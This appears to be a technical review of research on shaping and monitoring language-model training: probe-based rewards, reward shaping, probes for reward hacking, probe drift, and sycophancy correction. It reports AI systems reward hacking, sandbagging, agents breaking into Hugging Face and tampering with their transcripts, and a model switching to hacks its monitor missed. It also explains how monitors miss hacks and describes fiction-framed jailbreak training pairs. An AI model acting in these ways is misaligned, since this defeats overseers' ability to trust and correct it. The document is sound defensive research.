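After 360 training steps, hallucinations on held-out questions fell by 58 percent. This figure is for the whole system, in which probes flag doubtful claims as the model writes and the model makes 32 attempts at each. A probe helps pick the best attempt, and the software inserts it into the answer before the model continues.

Of the 58 points, 13 come from the inserted fixes. Another 35 come from their effect on the rest of the answer, since the model makes fewer false claims after a correction appears in the answer. The remaining 10 come from the model hallucinating less in its first drafts, even though the reward applied to the fixes and not to the drafts.

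| Version | Fall in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Model trained on probe rewards, by itself | 10% |
| Original model, with monitoring and inserted fixes | About 31% |
| Model fine-tuned on the graded fixes, same system | 39% |
| Model trained on probe rewards, same system | 58% |

More than half of the improvement therefore does not require reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model learned from the examples used to train the reward probes, and its first drafts did not improve. This comparison is based on one run. Picking the best of 32 attempts adds only a point or two to the last row.

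The trained model also dropped true claims too readily when they were flagged. About 15 percent of the flags in this system fall on claims that are actually true. The original Gemma kept between 29 and 44 percent of those claims, but the trained model kept almost none, because the reward rules never reward keeping a claim and always reward a clear, specific fix. The 58 percent already counts these dropped true claims as errors, and there is only about one per answer. But in about 3 percent of answers, a bad fix disrupted everything that followed. In one, the model wrote that it didn't know the court case it had been asked about, then alternated between describing the case and retracting the description.

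Other abilities changed little. Nine of ten standard benchmark scores moved by a point or less, and the tenth, MMLU, fell from 69.2 to 67.2 percent. First drafts averaged 63.4 claims, compared with 63.6 before training, so the drop in hallucinations did not come from making fewer claims. In a blind comparison, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9 percent of the time. Gemini also supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so a mistake it made consistently would count as a success. The researchers checked more than 500 of its labels by hand.

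### Cost, and the probes after training

Prasad and colleagues spent $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps. They estimate that Gemini's web searches alone would have cost $344,064 for the same number of rewards. This comparison leaves out the labels used to train the probes, which would cost very roughly $60,000 at the same price per request. Including them reduces the saving on a single run from about ninetyfold to about fivefold. Later runs on the same model could reuse the probes without paying for the labels again.

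Probes can read information from Gemma's activations that its own grades miss, although Gemma would be an even cheaper judge. A single attempt by the original model handled a hallucination properly 17 percent of the time. Choosing among 256 attempts using Gemma's grades raised this to 22 percent, while choosing with the probes raised it to 34 percent. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's own grades made the model hallucinate more.

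The probes seem to work about as well on the trained model as on the original. Reading each model's own activations, the monitoring probes detected 62 percent of the original model's hallucinations and 61 percent of the trained model's. When the reward probes selected among 32 attempts by the trained model, about 55 percent of the selected fixes succeeded, whether the probes read the trained model or the frozen copy.

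The result for the reward probes is weaker evidence than it looks. A single attempt by the trained model already succeeded 52 percent of the time, so using a probe to choose among attempts added only 3 points, compared with 14 for the original model. Training had presumably removed most of the attempts that a probe would reject, which leaves little room for a damaged probe to do noticeably worse.

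### How a reward tilts a model

*Features as Rewards* adds a concept to the reward. Working out what a reward does to a model helps explain what happens when developers subtract a concept instead.

Preference training and reinforcement learning usually limit how far the model can move from where it started. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of response y, and r(y) the reward. Training looks for new probabilities π that maximise

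Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the KL divergence, grows as π moves away from π₀, and β sets the price of moving. The probabilities must add up to 1, which a Lagrange multiplier μ enforces. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] − β − μ = 0

Since β and μ are the same for every response, this rearranges to

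π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the starting model with each response made more or less likely according to its reward.

Now suppose the reward contains something nobody intended, so that r(y) = intended reward + λs(y), where s(y) measures how strongly the response expresses a concept such as flattery. Training on

r′(y) = r(y) − λs(y)

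divides the factor exp(λs(y)/β) out of the tilt. The model no longer gains anything by flattering people.

For example, suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two equally good answers, one plain and one flattering, and raters score the flattering one 0.5 higher. With β = 0.25, the odds of the flattering answer become exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4 to 1, so the trained model flatters 88 percent of the time. If s is 1 for the flattering answer and 0 for the plain one, subtracting λs from the reward with λ = 0.5 returns the share to 50 percent. Raising λ to 1 lowers it to 12 percent, which is useful if the developers want less flattery than they started with. A negative λ would amplify the concept instead.

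Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward to edit, so the correction goes into its loss. For one pair of responses, the loss becomes

−ln σ(βΔ + λA)

Δ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response, minus how much it has raised that of the rejected one. A is how much more the preferred response expresses the concept, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The pair's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 − σ(βΔ + λA). At the start of training Δ is 0, so this factor is 0.5 for a pair whose responses are equally flattering. It is only 0.12 if the preferred response is much more flattering (λA = 2), and 0.88 if the rejected one is (λA = −2). The model therefore learns mostly from pairs where flattery can't explain the preference.

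Bhalla and colleagues regard preventative steering and inoculation prompting as versions of the same operation, in which the vector or the prompt accounts for the concept in place of s. This description fits inoculation better than strong steering, because Grant and colleagues found that strong steering could work even when it made the unwanted text harder to predict.

### Reading a preference dataset before training

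To find targets for the correction, Bhalla and colleagues run every preference pair through the model before preference training and use a sparse autoencoder to record which features are active in each response. A single feature is often too narrow to correspond to a behaviour, so they sort the features into 814 groups that tend to be active together. They also sort the pairs into 512 topics.

For each pair, a feature group's score is the share of its features that are active only in the preferred response, minus the share active only in the rejected one. They then compute

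difference = average score within a topic − average score on all other topics

In an invented example, features for refusing a request average −0.30 on crime fiction and 0.02 elsewhere. The difference of −0.32 suggests that training on the data makes the model refuse less when a request is framed as crime fiction.

Comparing a topic with the rest of the data removes effects that apply to all topics. Preferred responses are often longer, for example, so many features are active in them more often. The method ignores which response was preferred when it sorts the data into topics, because otherwise the sorting itself would create some of the differences it finds. The researchers also compute each difference on two halves of the data, and Goodfire's online viewer marks a result with a cross if its sign differs between the halves.

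A second version of the method finds preference pairs whose prompts share a concept, then tests which response features shift in those pairs. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that also rewards refusing harmless ones.

To test the predictions, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the preference data and compared its responses before and after. Predictions that started from response features accounted for 90 percent of the variation in how much different feature groups changed. Those that started from prompts accounted for 58 percent, probably because many groups of prompts make up only about 0.1 percent of the data. The test prompts came from the same dataset, so the 90 percent figure mostly concerns the model's behavior on familiar kinds of prompt and is less informative about surprises such as emergent misalignment.

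### Five planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the corrections on five traits they had deliberately added to the training data: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding any position on contested questions, and working the word "goblin" into everything. For each trait, they replaced 13,680 preference pairs, about 5 percent of the dataset, with pairs in which the preferred response showed the trait and the rejected one did not. They also rewrote 87,000 responses in the earlier instruction data, because preference training does not easily amplify behavior the model almost never shows.

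The planting worked. Goodfire's post about the research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, reports that the poisoned model mentioned goblins in about half its responses, in completely unrelated contexts.

For each trait, the researchers built a direction from separate examples. It told responses with the trait from neutral ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97 or higher. They then repeated the preference training with one of four interventions:

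- Steering added the direction to the activations at a strength of 3.
- Reward shaping subtracted the response's score along the direction, with a weight of 4 (2 for cheerfulness).
- Inoculation prompting asked for the trait in the prompt of the preferred response.
- Filtering removed individual words that scored above a threshold.

Steering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting reduced most of the traits substantially. Filtering was less reliable, except against the habit of mentioning goblins. Deleting the word "goblin" removes nearly all the evidence of that habit, but formality is spread across the vocabulary and grammar of a whole response, so a model can still learn it from the text that remains after filtering. Filtering out whole examples would have worked perfectly here, but the result would have been uninformative because it would only have undone the planting.

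This test favoured all four methods because the researchers knew exactly what trait they had planted and could generate clean examples of it, which is harder when a trait arises by accident.

### What was in Dolci

The dataset they had poisoned was Dolci, about 260,000 preference pairs that the research institute Ai2 uses to train its Olmo models. They also found problems in the original version.

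Training on the preference dataset improved the models' general abilities but made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. Many of the pairs that caused this use fiction as an excuse. In one, the prompt describes an imaginary world without ethics and asks the model, as a rogue AI, to find someone selling a certain substance. The preferred response plays along and the rejected one refuses. After training on such pairs, a model that used to refuse to explain an illegal gun modification "for a thriller" tried to help.

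The same thing happened in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, although the largest learned from a different preference dataset, Tülu 3. The models also refused fewer harmless requests after preference training, so they had become more compliant in general. Goodfire's *Probe Based Data Attribution* describes a similar problem in OLMo 2, Ai2's previous generation of models, where a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted emerged during preference training.

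In September 2026 Ai2 published its own account of the work, which explains why the cause could be found. Ai2 releases the individual preferred and rejected responses, the training recipes, and checkpoints from before and after each stage. Goodfire's researchers could therefore change one part of the process and compare the result with an official model, instead of guessing which stage was responsible. They traced part of the increase in harmful compliance to particular response pairs. Ai2 has an interest in showing that openness is useful, and it described Goodfire's experiments but did not replicate them. However, outsiders can download the same data and check the findings, which they can't do for most commercial models.

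Other findings were stranger:

- When people asked nonsensical but profound-sounding questions about physics, the trained model praised them. It was not noticeably more sycophantic otherwise.
- It added many more links to answers on sensitive topics, and nearly all of the links were invented.
- It became better at recognising which benchmark a question came from, which makes its benchmark scores harder to trust.
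- It wrote enthusiastic fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond. The rejected responses in the data had politely declined.

A developer might think to test for harmful compliance but wouldn't think to test for the fish, which is the best argument for searching the data without first deciding what to look for.

### Which corrections worked

| Problem in Dolci | Best correction | Result |
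|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Reward shaping | More refusals of harmful requests, with much of the gain in ability kept |
| Too much formatting | Word filtering or reward shaping | Close to the level before preference training, but other formatting changed too |
| Invented links | Best of several methods | Clear but partial reduction |
| Praise in physics, odd fan fiction, recognising benchmarks | Best of several methods | Lower on average, but not statistically significant |

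Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. It can also make a behavior rarer than it was at the start, as a larger λ did with flattery, whereas filtering can only stop the data from teaching the behavior. Developers can adjust λ to choose between more refusals and higher benchmark scores. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement here, although it had worked on the planted traits.

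Steering failed at first. The researchers wanted more refusals, so they steered the model toward refusal while it trained on the preferred responses, to make it learn refusal more strongly. But many of those responses comply with harmful requests, so the steering worked against the data, and the model adapted by responding less to the refusal direction. Steering worked better when they added the refusal direction on the rejected responses instead. Those contain the refusals that the data train the model to avoid, and the vector accounts for them as it accounts for an evil answer in preventative steering. Bhalla and colleagues think reward shaping avoids this conflict because it changes the loss and leaves open how the model satisfies it.

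### The assumption that concepts are independent

Subtracting λs from the reward is mathematically valid for any score s, but it is hard to justify assuming that s measures one concept and that nothing else in the reward depends on it. Bhalla and colleagues write the reward as a sum of contributions, one per concept. This requires the concepts to be statistically independent, which they usually aren't.

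Suppose raters add 0.5 to the reward for bold text and 0.5 for tables, and the developers want to remove only the incentive for bold text. If their probe for bold text gives bold text a score of 1 but also gives tables 0.6, subtracting 0.5 times the probe's score from the reward removes the incentive for bold text but also cuts the incentive for tables from 0.5 to 0.2.

The formatting experiment was designed to find such effects. The researchers targeted one of five habits at a time (bold text, emoji, tables, em dashes and horizontal rules) and counted all five by searching the text, without a judge model. Every method strongly affected habits it did not target. A linear probe trained to find one kind of formatting behaved more like a detector of formatting in general. Individual features from a sparse autoencoder were more selective but reduced the target habit less, perhaps because the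 autoencoder splits bold text into several features for different contexts and the researchers used only one.

Narrow behaviours such as sycophancy about physics cause a different problem, because the data contain few examples of sycophancy about other subjects. When the researchers subtracted a general sycophancy score with increasing weight, sycophancy fell only to roughly its level before preference training, which was already high. Large weights reduced general ability without reducing sycophancy further. By contrast, they could make a model much more playful by rewarding playfulness across the whole dataset, though ability declined steadily as the weight increased.

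The model kept writing fan fiction even after the researchers filtered matching examples out of the preference data. It had already learned to write such stories from the earlier instruction data, which contain a much larger group of them. Other preference pairs that reward fiction in general may then have strengthened the habit. A correction at one stage of training can't remove what the model learned at an earlier one, and even a perfect probe for these stories would miss the pairs that strengthen the habit indirectly.

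Bhalla and colleagues conclude that future methods need to represent how concepts are related. Developers could then discourage tables without discouraging formatting in general, or discourage agreement with false premises while keeping politeness. The researchers suggest removing the part of each narrow concept's score that a broader concept explains, but they have not yet tried it.

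## Watching a model's internals during a run

Bhalla and colleagues searched their preference data before training began, and Prasad and colleagues scored text with a frozen copy of the model. McGrath proposes a closed loop in which developers would read the internals of the model they are training and respond before the run ends. They could act on these measurements only if they were accurate, required little enough compute to take almost constantly, and remained meaningful after the weights had changed.

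### How accurate a monitor has to be

Suppose a monitor catches 85 percent of the attempts in which a model cheats and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. If a share p of all attempts involve cheating, the share of flags that are correct is

0.85p / (0.85p + 0.05(1 − p))

| Attempts that involve cheating | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% |

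The AI evaluation organisation METR (2025) found that the best text-reading monitors it tested caught 80 to 90 percent of bad behaviour at a false alarm rate of 5 percent. If half of all attempts involved cheating, developers could reasonably exclude every flagged attempt from training. But if only 1 in 100 did, they would discard about six honest attempts for each dishonest one.

The table also implies that a monitor gets less useful as an intervention succeeds, because cheating becomes rarer while honest attempts keep producing false alarms. Developers would have to raise the threshold during the run and accept missing more cheating.

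### Probes for reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) is about detecting reward hacking as it happens. Goodfire ran three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of rollouts (complete attempts at a task). In these rollouts, the models recognised that they were in an evaluation, reasoned about hidden tests, or copied solutions from memory after being told to solve the problem themselves. Recognising an evaluation isn't clearly cheating, unlike copying a remembered answer, so a stricter definition of reward hacking would presumably give lower rates.

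The researchers built the probes by finding a direction in activation space that accompanies hacking. They computed it as a difference between average activations on simple synthetic examples of code, much as researchers do for trait directions. They then checked what the direction represents by finding the internet text that activates it most strongly. One passage described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests without being fast in ordinary use. Another described an image-translation system that hid information it would need later in an almost imperceptible signal. Neither passage resembles the synthetic code, so the direction evidently responds to a fairly general idea of gaming a measure.

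However, both passages describe cheating rather than demonstrate it, so the probe might also flag an honest model that reads a warning about hidden tests or tells its user about a loophole. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that probes for harmful requests made this kind of mistake, flagging 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

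Goodfire reports that its probes detect hacking effectively, work well beyond their training data, and catch hacks that language models miss when monitoring written reasoning. An alternative to written reasoning is useful because a model may try to alter what its monitors read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation, and some tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

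But a monitor that reads the model's actions might be harder to beat. METR's best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 on reward hacking, and giving them the model's reasoning made little difference, apparently because a hack usually appears in the code. The reasoning helped much more in detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. METR cautions that its dataset has few natural examples of either behavior, and that those examples lack variety.

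It is also hard to tell how much of a probe's advantage comes from reading the network. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared several kinds of monitor on nine tasks about written reasoning. On six, the best monitor was either a probe or a simple classifier that counts distinctive words, and both beat the language-model monitors. The classifier doesn't use the network's internals, but like the probe, it was trained on examples of the task. A fair comparison for Goodfire's probes would therefore give a text classifier the same training examples.

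### Detecting a hack and preventing one

Goodfire demonstrated only detection in this work. It proposes that developers could pause a run to stop a hack in progress, or find and repair the broken environments and impossible tasks that encourage hacking before training further. It also hopes to keep models from learning to hack at all, and says it is researching how well these interventions would work.

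Repairing environments looks the most achievable, because developers can combine many uncertain flags. With the error rates above, 100 honest attempts at a task would produce about 5 flags, while 100 attempts that included 70 hacks would produce about 61. A person could then inspect the task before changing anything. Pausing a single attempt depends on a single flag, so it needs a more accurate probe.

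Preventing the habit is harder still, because developers would have to change what the model learns from a flagged attempt. Simply penalising those attempts is risky. When Ward and colleagues did so, their model replaced the hack the monitor could detect with one it missed. A probe that generalises well would miss fewer hacks, but only a training experiment could show whether it misses few enough to prevent the habit.

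### When the answers change length

A monitor can fail during a run just because the model starts to write differently. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes early experiments with probes that either averaged activations over a response or read only its last token. Responses easily escaped detection by these probes as they grew longer in training.

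Averaging a probe's scores over a whole response dilutes the signal from a short hack. In an invented example, a hack takes up 50 tokens, the probe scores each of them 2 and every other token 0, and the threshold is 0.1. In a 500-token response the average is 0.2, so the monitor flags the hack. In a 5,000-token response the average is 0.02, so the monitor misses it. Scoring each token separately avoids this, but the scores were hard to combine over long responses. The researchers settled on a probe that learns how much weight to give each token and produces one score for the whole response. They trained one at each of five layers, kept the most accurate, and set its threshold to flag 5 percent of honest responses.

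Developers can also hold the text fixed. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) proposes running the same 115 neutral prompts through every checkpoint. If h(k) is the average activation at checkpoint k and v is a trait direction, the drift along v is essentially

⟨h(k) − h(0), v⟩ / ‖h(0)‖

The prompts never change, so any drift must come from the weights. A regression then uses the drift along seven trait directions to forecast how misaligned the model has become. Calibrating the regression takes 100 to 160 checkpoints with known levels of misalignment, which is a lot of preparation for one kind of model. Because each trait direction v comes from the base model, the forecast could miss a trait that the model has begun to represent along another direction.

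### When concepts take shape

She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, tested when a model first becomes steerable. They took checkpoints of CrystalCoder, saved every 15,000 pretraining steps, and briefly fine-tuned each on dialogue so it could hold a conversation. At each checkpoint they built a new direction for each of six emotions and added it to the activations in ten layers. ChatGPT then rated how strongly the answers expressed the emotion.

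Steering towards anger had almost no effect until about 68 percent of the way through pretraining, when the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and never as strongly. The model could already express anger on request before steering could produce it. Around the time an emotion became steerable, its direction changed abruptly from one checkpoint to the next, so a direction found shortly before would have been unreliable afterwards.

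The researchers used the same steering strength at every checkpoint. If activations grow or shrink during training, the steering's size relative to them varies, which could make the change look sharper than it was. They acknowledge that their results on facts and common sense are also ambiguous. Steering lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones, but some of the model's early improvement may have come from pretraining itself.

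Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, tracked individual features by training separate sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two small Pythia models and matching features that activated on the same text. New features appeared about 40 times less often after the first 1 percent of training. By then, many of the longest-lasting features already activated on much the same text as at the end, but their directions were still almost as far from their final directions as random directions would be.

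To test how much direction matters, researchers restored about 50 long-lasting features in the finished model to the directions they had 1 percent of the way through training. In the smaller model, this raised the loss by 0.96, about as much as removing those features completely (0.90). In the larger one, the figures were 0.61 and 0.52. Some of the difference between the early and final directions may come from training a new dictionary at each checkpoint. Even so, the results suggest that developers could reuse labelled examples of a concept throughout pretraining, as long as they recomputed its direction from time to time.

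### Old probes on newer weights

Directions change less after pretraining, but enough to make an old probe less accurate. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models a list of names paired with tasks, followed by some distracting text, then asked for the task that belonged to one name. A probe read the right answer from the activations at the last token. During reinforcement learning of an open Olmo model, the accuracy of a fixed probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted to the later model reached 0.792, so about half of the fall came from using an old probe, and the rest came from the answer becoming harder to read.

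*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied one fixed sparse autoencoder throughout a run. By the end, only 72 percent of the features active in either the original or the trained model were active in both. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations almost as well as before, so its reconstruction error would have given little sign of the change. However, it was already fairly weak, leaving about half of the variance unexplained. The largest change in any feature was 0.013 in the early layers and 0.060 near the output, which is a reason to place probes well before the last layer.

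How well a probe transfers between models also depends on the position in the text that it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes for a text's authorship between models before and after post-training. The probes lost very little accuracy over the text itself, but more at the position where the model forms its answer. This could help explain Ravulapalli and Chadha's result, because their probe read that position. A reward-hacking probe can't entirely avoid the problem, because in text that a model writes itself, every token is also a position where the model forms the next one.

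Some probes keep working after the model is trained further. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to their instruction-tuned versions and to reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On prompts chosen to contain alarming words, the probes still clearly beat a classifier that read only the text. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a probe that forecasts benchmark results kept an AUROC of about 0.75 from step 200,000 of pretraining to the final checkpoint. Another type of probe, built with low-rank adapters, dropped from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints.

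How researchers build a probe affects how long it lasts. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) moved probes between different models and found that simple differences of means, like the one Goodfire used, transferred best. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested another approach, which describes each activation by its similarity to the activations on a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors. Suppose training rotates the whole activation space by a matrix R. An old direction then points the wrong way, but for any activation h and anchor a,

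cos(Rh, Ra) = cos(h, a)

so a probe that reads only these similarities is unaffected. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen models on refusals, anchored probes that used the whole depth of the network did hold up better than ordinary ones. They would still fail if training changed how a concept relates to the anchors.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports severe drift in CLIP, a model that links images to text. Ordinary fine-tuning erased about 80 percent of the concepts in the original dictionary, which then reconstructed activations worse than a guess of zero would have. To remedy this, the researchers added to the loss a penalty that controls how the features change. Developers could do the same to keep a monitor working, although the penalty also limits what a model can learn.

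### Why a good monitor can be a poor lever

In Drechsel and Herbold's comparison, activation values were best for detecting a concept and gradients were best for intervening on it. This suggests that developers who want to change a model's behaviour may need to push on a different direction from the one a probe uses to detect the concept.

They give timing as the reason. In their example, "she" and "he" can't be distinguished from activation values until the word is in the text, but an intervention has to act before then. The monitor's direction therefore describes the network after the concept has appeared, while a gradient describes what would make it appear.

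The entry of an activation that changes most when a model cheats may have no effect on what the model does next. Suppose an activation has two entries, and cheating raises them by 3 and 1 on average, with random variation of 1 in each. The first might record that the task has a hidden test, while only the second affects the model's next action.

| Direction | Separation of cheating from honesty | Effect of a push of length 1 |
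|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (3, 1) scaled to length one | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The difference of means is three times better for monitoring the cheating but three times worse for reducing it, because most of it lies along an entry that the cheating doesn't depend on. Suppressing it enough to stop the cheating would also erase the model's record of the hidden test.

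More complicated methods did not resolve the conflict. Drechsel and Herbold also trained a small encoder and decoder for each concept, which consistently made detection worse without consistently improving intervention. Features from ordinary sparse autoencoders had far less effect on behaviour than the gradient methods did. Methods with weaker effects can still be useful, though. Preventative steering uses directions made from activation values and works well on some traits.

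The ability to read a model's activations and the ability to change its answers by pushing them also develop at different times in training. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried to repair wrong answers at several training checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B by pushing activations towards the right answer. The table shows the share of wrong answers they repaired when they supplied the correct target and when a probe chose the target.

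| Pretraining step | Correct target supplied | Target chosen by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 1% |
| 8,000 | 80% | 19% |
| 143,000 | 89% | 64% |

At step 8,000, pushing the model toward a chosen target already worked, but the probe apparently picked the wrong target too often. When the probe picked the target and triggered an intervention whenever its prediction differed from the model's, overall accuracy fell slightly, from 25.5 to 23.8 percent. By the end of pretraining, the same procedure raised accuracy from 32.3 to 75.3 percent. The intervention layer varied between checkpoints, which may account for some of the improvement. Still, a closed loop that starts intervening too early could make a model worse, even if the same procedure works later.

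### What constant monitoring costs

Probes take very little computation. For a model with 32 billion weights and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers, a linear probe needs about 10,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the model needs about 64 billion. Encoding each token with a sparse autoencoder of 40,960 entries would add less than 1 percent to the model's computation. A judge model of the same size would roughly double it.

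The difference matters at the scale of current systems. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents that covered 481 million transcripts. If each had only 2,000 tokens, a judge would have to read almost a trillion tokens.

Storage is a bigger problem for probes. Saving the activations from one layer for a trillion tokens, at two bytes per number, would take about 10 petabytes, so developers would normally have to compute the probe's score as the model runs and discard the activations. If they later found that the probe had gone out of date, they would have to run the model again on the old text, using the checkpoint that generated it.

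Keeping a probe current also requires new labels from a stronger model or a person, as with the probes that Prasad and colleagues used as rewards. Labeling can cost much more than running the probe. A sensible compromise might be to run the probe on everything and have a judge check a small random sample, which would also reveal hacks the probe was missing.

### Monitoring OpenAI's training runs

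Most of the evidence on drift comes from open models whose checkpoints anyone can download. Goodfire's November agreement with OpenAI gives it a chance to try monitoring on a leading company's training runs. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the models with their own platform, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Mowshowitz. Depending on the assessment, outside groups can receive checkpoints, source code, training data, and access to monitoring systems and staff.

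Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so people will decide how to respond. This falls short of the automatic loop in McGrath's essay, but it is a reasonable start while nobody knows how often the alarms will be correct.

Critics doubt that the outside groups will see enough. In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the access is very narrow, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Access to checkpoints matters more than access to messages for reading activations,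 but if a probe's score suddenly jumps, the staff running the model are most likely to know whether someone had just changed the data.

METR, another of the four groups, will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed. If Goodfire monitors the same run, comparing its alarms with METR's findings would test internal monitoring much better than another benchmark would.

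## Correcting a finished model instead

The usual alternative to watching and adjusting a run is to let it finish, test the model, and train it a little more to correct whatever went wrong. In the earlier example, a company fine-tunes an assistant on customer conversations, most of them useful but some full of flattery. It could steer against the flattery during the run or correct the assistant afterwards.

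### Knowing about the problem in advance

To prevent the flattery, the company has to expect it before the run starts. Depending on the method, it also needs a direction, a probe or labelled examples, and a suitable strength. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) injected a sycophancy feature during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. Moderate injections left the model less sycophantic, but stronger ones degraded its output. Refusal of harmful requests did not consistently change with sycophancy, so the company would have to test it separately.

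The company also has to intervene at the right stage. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found that most sycophancy was in place before preference training, which researchers often blame for it. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on checkpoints of three open models. After instruction fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Later stages can still matter, though, since OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 percent during the final reinforcement learning.

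*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 13 checkpoints, base models seldom dropped a stated answer when a user objected, whereas every post-trained checkpoint did. On a similar test, the base models Yang tested gave up correct answers 59 to 78 percent of the time. The results may disagree because base models don't hold conversations well, which makes them hard to test this way. Either way, a company that guarded against this behavior only during the preference stage would have started too late.

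Correcting a finished model doesn't require knowing where a habit came from. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a simple version that needs no theory of the model's internals. The researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then add a sentence in which the user favours a wrong option, and train the model to give the recorded answer anyway. But the user is wrong in every training example, so the model might also learn to ignore users who are right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns about this kind of side effect.

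### Testing and undoing a fix

A finished model stays the same while people test it, so the company can measure the flattery, apply a correction and measure again. With a training-time intervention, the company needs a second run without the intervention to find out what the model would otherwise have learned. It can also easily undo a failed correction by going back to the saved model, but after a failed prevention it has to repeat the run.

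In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods that correct ten failures, including sycophancy. The agents proposed methods, tried each one on the same small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and used the scores to choose what to try next. They scored roughly 150 methods per failure. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, because optimising a single one did not produce a fix that generalised. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Nearly all the sycophancy methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

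The fixes were partial and had side effects. In two comparison runs, the agents closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the original model's sycophancy scores and perfect ones. For every failure, the best method also lowered scores for following instructions, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers' check for lost ability didn't flag these drops because its test sets were too small to detect any below about 11 to 13 points.

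Chen, Wen and Kirchner also had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early checkpoint of the more capable Opus 4.8. About 2,400 examples brought the checkpoint's score on an automated audit of all ten failures to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The checkpoint had not yet been through most of its alignment training, so it was not quite a finished model. They did not test whether any of their improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

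A corrected model can also pass a test and still have the habit. *Conditional misalignment* reports that misaligned models fine-tuned on helpful and harmless answers could pass safety evaluations but misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the original training. The company's assistant might likewise do well on general tests but flatter people again in what looks like a customer conversation. Inoculation prompting has the same weakness, so preventing a trait during training does not necessarily avoid this problem.

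### How quickly the habit returns

By the time the company corrects the assistant, the flattery is already in its weights, and the correction may only hide it, leaving it quick to relearn. In the u × v calculation used for gradient routing, suppose u is a feature's response to a customer's opinion and v is its effect on the answer, both starting at 1. A correction could stop most of the flattery by cutting v to 0.1 and leaving u at 1. If later data reward flattery, the speed of relearning is proportional to u² + v². That sum is 1.01 for the corrected model and 0.02 for a model where u and v are both 0.1, so the corrected model would relearn the habit about 50 times faster at first.

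He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, measured how fast a real habit returns. They trained models to follow planted hints to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. Some hints claimed that an expert had already given the answer, which makes this habit a close relative of sycophancy. They then corrected the models in several ways:

- Fine-tuning used 1,000 questions with hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer.
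- GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to each prompt, rewarded the right answer and penalised the hinted one.
- PEARL, their own method, adds harder starting points to GRPO. It cuts off one of the misbehaving model's answers partway, has the model in training continue from there, and rewards it for recovering.

To correct the flattering assistant, PEARL would start a reply with praise for a bad idea, then reward the model for going on to explain what is wrong with the idea.

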